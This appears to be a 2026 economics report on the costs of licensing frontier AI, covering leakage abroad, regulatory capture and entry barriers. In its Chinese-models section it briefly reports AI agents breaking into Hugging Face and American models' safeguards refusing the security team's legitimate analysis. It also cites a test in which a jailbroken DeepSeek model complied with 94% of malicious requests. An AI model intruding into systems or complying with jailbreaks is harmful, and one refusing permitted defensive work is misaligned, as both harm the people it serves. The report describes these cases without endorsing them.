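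Most of the national loss comes from the larger companies, although the evidence is clearest just below the threshold. The 5% estimate depends on patenting rising more slowly above 50 employees, which could have other causes. Aghion and colleagues found no such change in British and American data, which makes the rules a more likely explanation. But their sample contains only companies that started with 10 to 100 employees, so the estimate is much less certain for a company with 5,000.

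### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

A third method compares fields of research in which companies need different amounts of time to prove that a product works. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams did this for cancer drugs in 2015. Patients with advanced cancer often die within months, so a trial can quickly show whether a drug helps them live longer. Trials in early-stage cancer may take many years, and trials of preventive drugs even longer.

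Drug companies usually apply for a patent before clinical trials begin, and the patent lasts 20 years from the application. If the trials take three years, the company has 17 years of protected sales, but if they take 15, it has only five. Trials take longer for cancers whose patients live longer, and Budish and his co-authors found that companies did less research on those cancers, as one would expect if the wait deterred them.

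The difference could also have a scientific cause, since there may be fewer promising drugs for early-stage cancers. Blood cancers are a useful check because regulators have long accepted surrogate endpoints for them, such as blood counts, so trials can be short even when patients live for years. Research on these cancers was relatively plentiful, which suggests that the length of trials matters.

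Some of the missing research on early-stage cancer may have moved to advanced cancer. Comparing the two fields would then count each moved trial twice, as with venture deals that moved from Europe to America after the GDPR. Patients with early-stage cancer would still lose, but patients with advanced cancer would gain something. The method also misses anything that affects both fields equally. A high fixed cost of applying for approval, for example, would make the estimated loss too small.

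### Running the economy without the rule

A structural model uses equations fitted to real data to describe how companies and customers make decisions. Researchers can then remove a rule from the equations and see what changes. Aghion and colleagues did this for the French rules. They estimate that the rules reduce innovation in the whole economy by 5.7% and annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. They put the welfare loss at the equivalent of at least 2.2% of consumption, about twice what earlier studies found by assuming that technology would have been the same without the rules. An earlier version of the paper estimated a 5.4% fall in innovation. It attributed four fifths of this fall to less innovation per company, and the rest to fewer new companies and a shift towards smaller ones.

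The model improves on simple comparisons by accounting for companies taking business from each other. When one French company innovates less, its rivals keep product lines they would otherwise have lost. But the model includes no foreign countries to which research could move. It also treats the rules purely as a tax, so it leaves out any value French workers get from works councils and safety committees.

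An older study, *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services*, modeled telephone services in Indiana. After the state stopped regulating the telephone company by its rate of return, the company created new services three times as fast and expected approval delays almost disappeared. The model predicts that the company would have offered 12 times as many new services if the lighter rules had applied all along. That estimate is probably too high if the company had saved up ideas while waiting for the rules to change.

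### Were the missing products any good?

The Indiana figure also counts a minor calling feature the same as a major new service. Suppose ten planned products would be worth $512 million, $256 million, $128 million and so on, halving each time down to $1 million, and a rule adds $10 million to the cost of each. Companies that know these values will drop the last four, which are 40% of the products but worth only $15 million, or 1.5% of the total value. If the rule instead removes four products for reasons unrelated to their value, perhaps because their founders can't raise $10 million in advance, the average loss is 40% of the total value.

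The French evidence is closer to the first case, since the rules reduced only minor patents, judging by the patents' later citations and how new their text was. The apps that developers never launched after the GDPR may be closer to the second, since few developers can tell in advance which apps will succeed.

All four methods also tend to leave out some spillovers, a product's benefits to people other than its buyers and makers. Pakes mentions that companies may never start work on the next product if they expect regulators to delay it too, and this spillover is especially hard to measure.

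### Harms that never happened

The harms a rule prevents are as invisible as the products it prevents. The same methods can estimate them, but often less well. Thalidomide's effects in Europe showed Americans what the FDA had mostly kept out, much as later phone sales showed what the FCC had delayed, but that comparison was possible only because other countries had already suffered the harm. Comparing companies on either side of a threshold also misses benefits that everybody shares, as it did with section 404.

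A long period without an accident is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The United States has gone 47 years without another core meltdown, which is statistically compatible with any annual probability from almost zero to about 6%. That record also comes from an industry that had to follow the stricter rules, so the probability of a meltdown without them has to be estimated with a model.

Like missing products, prevented harms may not be typical. Fear of lawsuits would stop companies from causing many of them even without a rule, so counting those would exaggerate what the rule achieves. But a company worth $10 billion can lose no more in court over a $100 billion disaster than over a $10 billion one, so a rule may matter most for the worst harms.

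In the dispute over voicemail, neither the cost of delay nor the benefit of the restriction could be observed directly. In 1981 the FCC refused to let AT&T offer voicemail as part of its ordinary telephone service, because it feared that AT&T would make telephone customers pay for it. Hausman estimates that the delay cost customers more than $1 billion a year, while the harm that the FCC feared would have been less than $100,000. Rosston replied that the FCC may have been using voicemail to press the telephone companies to open their local networks to competitors, which could have been worth more or less than voicemail, but he gave no figure for that benefit. Both men had a stake in the argument. Hausman, for example, had testified for the local telephone companies in a related FCC case.

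### How wide should the range be?

Mobile phones are close to the best case for measurement, because economists know what customers later paid and roughly how long the delay lasted. Even so, estimates of the loss from a one-year delay range from about $2.4 billion to $49.8 billion, a factor of about 20. For products that never appeared, in the invented example, the value of the same number of missing products could vary by a factor of 27, and the choice of demand curve could double that.

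An estimate of the innovation lost to licensing frontier AI could not draw on later sales or a count of missing models, so a hundredfold range, from a tenth of the central figure to ten times it, would be reasonable. If lost innovation makes up most of a licence's cost and the central estimate of p* is 1% a year, the range for p* is 0.1% to 10% a year, before accounting for uncertainty about how much risk the licence removes.

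## Do restrictions at home push research and firms abroad?

Some of the innovation that a rule seems to destroy happens in another country instead. This is a mixed blessing for a licence meant to prevent a catastrophe, because the dangerous work may happen abroad too.

People and companies can respond to a restriction in four ways, and each has a different cost.

| Response | What the restricting country loses | What happens to the risk |
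|---|---|---|
| People move | Expertise and taxes | It follows them, usually slowly |
| Firms move | Jobs, taxes and the regulator's access | It depends on the new host's rules |
| Foreign rivals take over the work | Sales and technical leadership | It continues under somebody else's rules |
| Firms withhold the product | Use of the product | It barely changes if the harm can cross borders |

If a company kept a model out of Italy but sold it everywhere else, Italians would lose the product and gain almost no safety, because a criminal in another country could still use the model to attack an Italian hospital.

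### Stem cells after 2001

The best-studied research case began on 9 August 2001, when President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists usually destroy an embryo to obtain these cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue. As Levine (2006) explains in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, Bush said that more than 60 lines would qualify, but five years later only 21 did. Privately funded research remained legal, but the federal government funds most academic research in basic biomedicine.

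Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted the later papers that cited 16 important early papers on stem cells, separating American authors from foreign ones. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. RNA interference was a suitable comparison group for difference-in-differences because both fields took off in 1998 after American breakthroughs and no government had restricted RNA interference.

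American follow-up work in 2002 and 2003 was nearly 59% below the level this comparison implied. The gap shrank to 29% in 2004–2007, and in 2007 alone it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Over the whole period after 2001, the gap was about 35–40%.

Output had already fallen by 51% in 2001. The August policy can hardly explain that drop, since a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues point to the uncertainty that followed Bush's election in late 2000. Consistent with this, the National Institutes of Health cancelled its first review of grant applications in April 2001, days before it was due. If Furman and colleagues are right, a country could lose research while its legislature is still debating a licence.

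The recovery was uneven. Output at the 25 leading American universities fell by about 33% on average but recovered almost completely from 2004. Output elsewhere in the United States fell by 46% and recovered only partly. Rich universities could replace the federal money. Harvard's stem cell institute, for example, opened in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept this research physically separate from anything the government paid for. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

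Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded instead that the policy had no significant effect on total American output in the field. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and found American authors on 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem cell research.

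Much of the disagreement is about timing. Scientists published only 42 of these papers in the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so a decade's total mostly reflects the later years, when Furman and colleagues also found a recovery. A large early loss is therefore compatible with a normal share over the decade. Neither paper measures what the lost early research would have led to, so they can't show whether the loss mattered.

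Countries that restricted the research itself are a closer parallel to a refused licence. In Vakili and colleagues' data, ten countries with tight rules, including Germany, Japan and Italy, produced only 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, but 28% of other stem cell papers. Countries with flexible rules produced 54% and 43%. This doesn't show that the missing German and Japanese work moved to Britain or Israel, because every other country's share would also have risen if German laboratories had stopped and nobody had replaced them.

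### Did the scientists leave?

In the most famous departure, Roger Pedersen left the University of California for Britain in 2001, citing political uncertainty. Levine notes that Pedersen had decided to go before Bush announced the policy.

Levine also surveyed American scientists about job offers. Heads of stem cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as heads of other biomedical laboratories to have had an offer from abroad in the past year, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), a blog post that quotes his results. About 12% had offers from both inside and outside the country. But scientists may not have accepted these offers, and universities everywhere compete for people in a popular field. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010) shows that permissive policies help to predict which countries these scientists prefer, but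 they may not move to those countries.

The addresses on scientists' papers are better evidence of where they moved. These show a small rise in moves abroad in 2003, which soon reversed and could easily have been chance. Moves to California rose after its voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in November 2004. By 2010 American stem cell research was concentrated in the few states that funded it, and California accounted for 30% of papers. Researchers seem to have found it much easier to change funders, co-authors or states than to move abroad.

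### Encryption and the rise of foreign suppliers

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software, which scrambles data so that outsiders can't read it. American companies could still develop the software and sell it at home, but foreign customers had to buy a weaker American product or find another supplier.

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong methods. One German company, Brokat, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers, and within about four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so American export controls had helped a foreign rival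 build a much larger business than the one they covered.

The count of products is weaker evidence than Brokat's story. Demand for encryption was growing everywhere with the internet, so foreign companies would have launched many of these products anyway. Hoffman and his co-authors did not measure sales or fully update their list of American products, which was longer than the foreign one in 1997 (963 against 656). Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, helped pay for the research.

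The U.S. Department of Commerce argued that export controls on encryption could work because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. A 1996 government study gave this argument some support, finding that American software still dominated world markets. The government nevertheless loosened the controls in stages from late 1996. By September 1999, it planned to allow exports of encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

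### Crops and factories

European restrictions on genetically modified crops produced several of these responses. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow very few. Farmers in North and South America adopted them widely, and Europe imports their soya to feed its livestock. In 2012 the German company BASF said it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing the lack of acceptance in much of Europe. Regulation was only part of the reason, since the move also brought BASF closer to the farmers who bought its seeds.

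Economists have looked for the same effect in polluting industries. American counties that miss federal air quality standards face stricter rules than counties that meet them. Michael Greenstone estimated that between 1972 and 1987 the counties under stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Jobs that moved to a neighbouring county with looser rules count twice in that figure, once as a loss and once as a gain, like any venture deals that moved across the Atlantic after the GDPR.

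Moves between countries appear to be smaller. Climate economists define leakage as the extra emissions abroad for every tonne a country cuts at home. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion collected 310 estimates, which typically ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. The estimates come from economic models, so they depend on assumptions about trade. Steelworks and steel are also expensive to move, whereas a developer can send a trained AI model across the world in hours.

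### AI products that arrived late in Europe

So far, AI companies have more often held back products from Europe than moved out of it. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but not in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection regulator had raised concerns. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU about five months after their American release in October 2024, and blamed European competition law for the delay. In 2024 Meta's licence for models that can interpret images excluded developers based in the EU. Because Meta published the models' weights, individuals could still download them, so the exclusion mainly deterred companies with lawyers.

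None of these cases involved a rule against catastrophic risk, and companies have commercial reasons to blame regulators for a late launch. Still, the cases show that firms will give up several months of sales when a rule is unclear or expensive to follow.

Italy went further in March 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and the company blocked ChatGPT there. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that, compared with programmers in other European countries, Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading internet blocks increased. Users therefore lost some time, but many probably went on using the product. OpenAI restored the service after about four weeks, having added privacy information and an age check.

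In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was still a draft. Within days he said that it had no plans to leave, and it later opened offices in Dublin and Paris. Companies may carry out future threats, but legislators should give more weight to what companies have done under similar rules than to what they say while a bill can still be amended.

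### Chinese open-weight models

Users who can't get or afford an American model may be able to use a Chinese one without evading a block. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. By April 2026, Chinese models also handled more than 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers choose between many models.

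Most use of Chinese models isn't leakage from American restrictions. Even the Manhattan Institute, which wants American laboratories to publish more models, says that Chinese models win largely on price. But they are also a ready substitute when an American model is restricted. In July 2026, AI agents later traced to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, and the safeguards on leading American models blocked its security team's requests for help in analysing the attack. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own servers.

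An attacker could make the same switch, and the substitute might refuse fewer harmful requests. In a 2025 test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Weaker safeguards would raise *g*, the extra danger of activity that moves out of the licence's reach. The gap may be different for newer models.

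The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the best Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the United States kept a model with dangerous hacking skills off the market, a foreign model with similar skills might be available for download within four to seven months. Defenders could use that time to repair software, but a national licensing rule alone could not keep the capability out of circulation.

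Slowing frontier development in the United States could also shorten its lead over China. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between model generations would total four to six months over two waits. If Chinese developers kept their pace and American ones gained nothing from the wait, most or all of the present lead would disappear.

Chinese developers may not keep their pace, however, because some of their progress seems to depend on American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. Distillation requires access to the original model, so a licence that delayed an American release would also delay the copy. One of the most important unknowns for American licensing is therefore how much of the four to seven months depends on copying.

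### What keeps a developer in place

AI developers need chips and electricity, which makes it harder for them to relocate. American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so a laboratory that moved there would have trouble getting them. A friendly country with chips and spare electricity would be a more realistic destination, but large data centres take years to build. However, developers can rent computing power abroad without moving their offices, so a licence required only for training in the United States would be easier to avoid than one that also covers American companies' work overseas.

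Whether researchers would move is harder to judge. A frontier laboratory depends on a fairly small number of them, and rivals abroad would gladly hire them. The stem cell evidence suggests that even scientists with foreign offers mostly stay if they can find another way to do the work at home. More might leave under a ban with no alternative funding and no permissive state.

Customers give a regulator the most power, because moving a laboratory abroad doesn't exempt a company from a rule that applies to every model sold in the country. Suppose a company earns $2 billion a year in one market and $100 million in another, and compliance would cost $300 million a year in each. The company would comply in the first and withhold its product from the second. The EU can often make foreign firms follow its rules because its market is large. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to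 Tomorrow*, observe that Britain lacks the same "market-shaping power". The United States has a large market and also hosts many of the leading developers, so it has more control than either.

Controlling access to customers gives a government little leverage over a developer that gives its model away. A company with little American revenue has little to lose by ignoring an American licensing requirement, and people can still download its weights. That control also doesn't stop a company that complies in one market from selling an untested model in another.

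### Is there a defensible range for leakage?

The open-weight lag gives a rough upper limit. Suppose a licence permanently withholds a dangerous capability, would-be attackers switch to an equivalent open-weight model as soon as one exists, and attempted attacks are spread evenly over time. With a lag of *l* months, the share of attempts that leaks over *T* months is

λ = (*T* − *l*) / *T*

For a lag of four to seven months, leakage is 42–67% over the first year and 88–93% over five years. Even if foreign models were no more dangerous than American ones, leakage of two thirds would leave the licence with only a third of its efficacy and triple p*, and leakage of nine tenths would raise p* tenfold.

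The lower limit on leakage is close to zero. If foreign developers mostly copy American releases, withholding an American model also holds back its foreign substitutes, and some attackers would fail to run a large model on their own hardware. Leakage from laboratories moving abroad is probably much smaller than the upper limit, but the 5–25% found for carbon emissions is only a loose analogy. No country has yet licensed the training of frontier models, so nobody has observed how many developers would leave.

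The evidence is consistent with first-year leakage of anywhere from almost none to about two thirds if only the United States adopted a licence. Narrowing that range would require a better estimate of how quickly foreign developers could advance without American models to copy.

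## Would established developers capture the regulator?

A developer that stays in the country can still weaken licensing by winning over the regulator. A captured regulator may keep out the developer's rivals, overlook its mistakes, or both. Economists have a persuasive theory of why this would happen, but much less evidence of how often it does.

### Why a few firms can beat millions of customers

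The theory comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler argues that an industry can profit from the state's unique power to tax people or forbid them to trade. The obvious thing to ask for is cash, but a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it, so an industry with political influence usually prefers control over entry. His example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the refiners if they had not had to share it with newcomers.

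Voters put up with this because each of them loses so little. In the invented example from the first section, the protected firm gained $180 million a month while a customer who bought one unit paid $2 more. That customer has little reason to spend an evening reading about licensing rules, and an election settles hundreds of issues at once. The firm gains enough to justify hiring lobbyists, and a handful of firms can organise more easily than millions of customers. Firms can also offer politicians votes and money. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit.

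He tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, where trucks were poor substitutes. His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. He tried to predict when each state first licensed barbers, lawyers and nine other occupations from each occupation's size and concentration in cities, and only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant.

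States with a lot of livestock, where farmers were organised enough to object, licensed veterinarians later. Investors, chip makers and large business customers are among the potential losers from a frontier AI licence, and like those farmers they are much better organised than barbers' customers. Stigler's theory therefore gives less reason than it may seem to expect a licence that suits only the leading developers.

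Sam Peltzman generalised the theory in 1976 by assuming that politicians seek support from customers as well as firms. Suppose a protected firm's service costs $10 a unit to supply, customers buy 100 million units at that price, and each extra dollar reduces sales by 10 million units. The firm would make the most profit at $15. Raising the price from $10 to $11 earns the firm $90 million and costs customers $95 million. Raising it from $14 to $15 earns the firm only another $10 million and costs customers $55 million. A politician who wants votes from customers as well as money from the firm would therefore keep the price below $15.

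In his essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), Peltzman adds that industries often fight a new regulator, then play a leading part in what it does. They can also firmly defend an old one, as he saw in 1971 when he worked on a White House plan to let trucks and railways compete. The House Republican leader, Gerald Ford, told the planners that truckers and their union had frightened his members, and the plan went no further. As president a few years later, Ford made the same reform a priority because inflation had made falling prices politically valuable. Within five years the whole agenda was law, and transport prices fell.

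### Airlines, shops and the missing evidence

A famous example of capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which from 1938 decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. By 1971 it had not approved any new trunk airline, meaning one that flies the main long-distance routes. A separate agency had been in charge of safety since 1958, so safety can't easily explain the lack of new airlines. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, which the board didn't control, charged much less for trips of similar length.

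Congress began to remove the controls in 1978, although most airlines opposed the change. The board closed at the end of 1984. New airlines entered, and inflation-adjusted average fares fell. But fares were already falling before 1978 as aircraft improved, and fuel became cheaper in the 1980s, so the fall after 1978 overstates the effect of the board's rules.

In a 2002 paper, Simeon Djankov and three co-authors counted the official steps, days and fees required to start a business in 85 countries. Countries with heavier rules had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but not better public or private goods. We would expect this pattern if officials used permits to collect bribes. However, badly governed countries may have both corruption and heavy rules for other reasons, and a permit to open a shop is a poor model for a licence meant to prevent a catastrophe.

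In a 2006 review of research on regulatory capture, Ernesto Dal Bó called the empirical evidence on its causes and consequences "scarce". Moss and Carpenter quote him in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* and say this was still broadly correct when they wrote.

### How to tell capture from a rule that happens to suit large firms

A rule can favour large firms even if nobody has captured the regulator. Drug approval and the 2010 banking reforms did so by imposing fixed costs, as Peltzman points out in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). For this reason, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture too readily. They give the example of an 1892 letter in which a railway lawyer predicted that the Interstate Commerce Commission would increasingly take the railways' view. Scholars have cited it ever since as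 proof that the railways captured the commission, but it is evidence only of what someone with a stake in the outcome expected.

Another supposed case of capture dates from 1927, when the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters. Later writers blamed the big stations, which would have faced more competition, but Moss and a co-author found almost no evidence for this. Every major interest group supported the decision, including listeners and radio manufacturers.

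Carpenter and Moss require three things before they accept a claim of capture:

- An account of what the rule would look like if it served the public, specific enough for evidence to contradict it.
- Proof that the industry acted to change the rule and meant to.
- Proof that the rule then moved away from the public's interest and towards the industry's.

This standard is hard to meet, and much lobbying happens in private, so failing to prove capture is only weak evidence that there is none. The second requirement is especially difficult when officials adopt the industry's view in good faith, which the same book calls cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between capture that keeps out rivals and corrosive capture, in which firms try to weaken the regulator. They think the corrosive kind is probably more common now.

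### Do Anthropic and OpenAI want a licence that suits them?

Critics accuse the leading developers of trying to keep out rivals. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford the rules that Amodei proposes. It adds that a slower pace would let loss-making developers spend less on training without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them. Amodei also wants a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety, and the article argues that they would use it to form a cartel. It notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose AI companies also lose money, have endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

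The most specific charge is that Anthropic's draft bill would cover smaller models than existing state laws do. A critic quoted by the conservative blog HotAir says that the bill's threshold is 10²⁵ training operations, about 1% of the computing power used to train current frontier models, while the threshold in the California and New York laws is 10²⁶. HotAir also quotes Amodei's reply that Anthropic never meant to burden smaller companies and that all the rules it has supported fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier ones.

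The critic has a point on the first test. If models at 1% of the frontier can't cause a catastrophe, licensing them adds cost without improving safety. But the EU uses the same threshold, and so does the House bill from Sanders's allies, who want to ban what Anthropic is trying to build. The threshold is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

On the second test, Anthropic has acted, since it wrote a bill and showed it to members of Congress. Its intentions are in dispute. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if its rivals pay more. Lancieri and Zingales mention that Hewlett-Packard pushed for stricter environmental controls for that reason. Amodei's proposed wait between model generations would likewise delay Anthropic slightly less than rivals that don't already have a waiting period. But developers near the frontier would have to admit evaluators and risk a government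 veto, while small companies would not.

A company can be both sincere and self-interested. The American Conservative compares the supporters of AI rules to the "bootleggers and Baptists" who favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers for profit.

The third test can't be applied yet, because Congress has not passed a licensing law that anyone could have shaped to their advantage. The cartel theory also has an economic weakness. HotAir complains that the law would bind only American developers, while Chinese open-weight models cost up to 30 times less. If so, American companies could not raise prices much without losing customers to those models. A cartel would work only if the law also shut out the Chinese models, which HotAir suspects is the aim.

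### Industry influence on AI rules so far

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of influence on AI rules, found more signs of pressure to weaken regulation than of firms asking for barriers to entry. It listed 27 ways in which companies and governments might bend regulation and identified 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common were ignoring existing laws and interpreting them in contentious ways. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

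These counts can't show how much capture occurs, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. They chose 25 articles because they dealt with capture, and lobbying appeared in 40% of these but in only 3% of the 75 drawn from Reuters. Two people read each article separately and identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100, then settled the rest by discussion. Their list of mechanisms also includes behaviour such as complaining about unfair rules, which falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard.

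Opponents of licensing also have substantial funding. According to Birhane and colleagues, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg formed a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. Brockman's involvement is in tension with Altman's support for slowing down. Because both sides are well funded, neither is likely to get exactly the rule it wants, as Peltzman's version of the theory implies. But the companies that oppose a licence now would still try to shape it if it passed.

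### Who would the regulator learn from?

Established developers may influence the regulator more through its staff and information than through donations. Frontier AI expertise is concentrated in a few companies, so a new agency would hire from them, and some officials would later go to work for them. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of people moving between government and industry, six of them in the United States. In four of the ten, officials still owned a stake in a company while in office.

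In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Dickinson (2026) expects companies such as Google to shape the rules meant to restrain them, partly because regulators will have to ask them how the technology works. He would rather leave AI to the courts and to general laws on fraud and injury. Moss and Carpenter cite a less pessimistic theoretical model, in which an honest regulator of a complex field may favour the firms it relies on for information, yet can still serve the public better than either a ban or no regulation would.

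Outside evaluators would help only if they are independent of the developers. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. The magazine also says that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and takes no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. These links are a reason for concern but not evidence that anyone softened a finding. Listed companies also pay their own auditors, and those auditors miss a lot. Amodei's plan would allow government employees to do the evaluations instead.

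A licence can also become less effective without any capture if the developer controls the evidence. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a company does exactly as much as its customers can see. In the paper's worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, harm has a 60% chance if the company takes no precautions, and it would be best for society to remove the whole risk. When customers can't easily switch and nobody audits the company independently, it meets every visible requirement but cuts the risk only to 37%. Easier switching lowers the risk to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The company would look equally safe in all three cases to anyone who saw only the paperwork.

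### Favours and punishments from the White House

In Stigler's theory of regulation, regulators serve the industry they regulate. If approvals are discretionary, companies may also have to serve the politicians in charge. This would be a problem even if no company had tried to influence the rules, and it could hurt the leading developers as much as newcomers.

The restrictions of June and July 2026 make the danger concrete. The Center for American Progress notes that since February the Defense Department had been fighting in court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute. OpenAI signed its own contract with the department the day after Anthropic tried to negotiate. The think tank warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a company his family had invested in, or give his own party early access before an election. Officials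 could also make approval depend on a model's answers about politics.

None of this shows that the government restricted Anthropic's models out of spite. Anthropic had itself announced that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had to wait as well. Better evidence would be a clear difference in how the government treated two equally capable models, one from a company friendly to it and one from a critic. Outsiders can't make that comparison while the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished.

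Favouritism can do damage even if officials never openly abuse their power. If developers believe that approval depends on goodwill, they have a reason to donate, hire former officials and keep quiet about policies they dislike. A start-up without contacts in Washington would be at a disadvantage unrelated to the safety of its model.

### What capture does to p*

Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if it makes a rule less useful and strong if it makes the rule worse than having none, which happens when the loss from capture is greater than the rule's benefit minus its cost.

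For a licence, *B* is *p* × *e* × *L* and *K* is *D* + *I*. If capture removes a share *s* of the efficacy and raises the total cost by a share *h*, then

*C* = *s* × *p* × *e* × *L* + *h* × (*D* + *I*)

and p* is multiplied by (1 + *h*) / (1 − *s*). In the invented example, with a 2% annual chance of catastrophe, the effects are:

| Effect of capture | Benefit a year | Cost a year | p* a year |
|---|---|---|---|
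| None | $200 billion | $100 billion | 1% |
| Efficacy falls by a quarter, cost rises by a quarter | $150 billion | $125 billion | 1.67% |
| Efficacy falls by a third, cost rises by a third | $133 billion | $133 billion | 2% |
| Efficacy falls by half, cost rises by half | $100 billion | $150 billion | 3% |
| Efficacy falls by 80%, cost falls by 40% | $40 billion | $60 billion | 3% |

The last row shows corrosive capture, in which the firms have persuaded the regulator to drop most of the tests. The licence is cheaper than before but three times as hard to justify. Political favouritism would look more like the fourth row, because an ally's dangerous model would be approved while a critic's safe one waited.

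None of the studies above measures *s* or *h*, but the table's method shows that capture should most worry supporters of the licence with lower estimates of the risk. Someone who puts the annual chance of catastrophe at 1.2% would turn against the licence if capture removed a tenth of its efficacy and added a tenth to its cost. Someone who puts it at 5% would support the licence until capture had removed 70% of its efficacy and raised its cost by half, and would do better to repair a moderately captured regulator than to abolish it.

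## How much would a licence add to the entry barriers that frontier AI already has?

A licence that favours established developers does less harm if few newcomers could have reached the frontier anyway. Frontier developers now spend billions of dollars a year, so the cost of extra tests and paperwork looks trivial by comparison. It looks much larger for smaller companies, and a rule written for the biggest developers can come to cover smaller ones as training gets cheaper.

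### Chips, power, staff and data

Computing power is the largest expense. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on it in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving customers took only $2.38 billion of that, while training, research and internal use took an estimated $5.93 billion or more. *The finances of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the bill for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

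The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of these costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only a tenth of it on final runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the cost of the most expensive single run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4's.

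A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Most developers rent capacity instead, but they have to book early. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has signed contracts worth roughly $800 billion. A newcomer would have to make similar but smaller commitments, often to a competitor, before it had anything to sell. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and compete with it, and Amazon and Google also invest in it.

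Staff are the other large cost. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model, hardware for 47–67% and energy for 2–6%. The cost of data is harder to estimate, because developers generate some of it with their own models and count that cost as compute.

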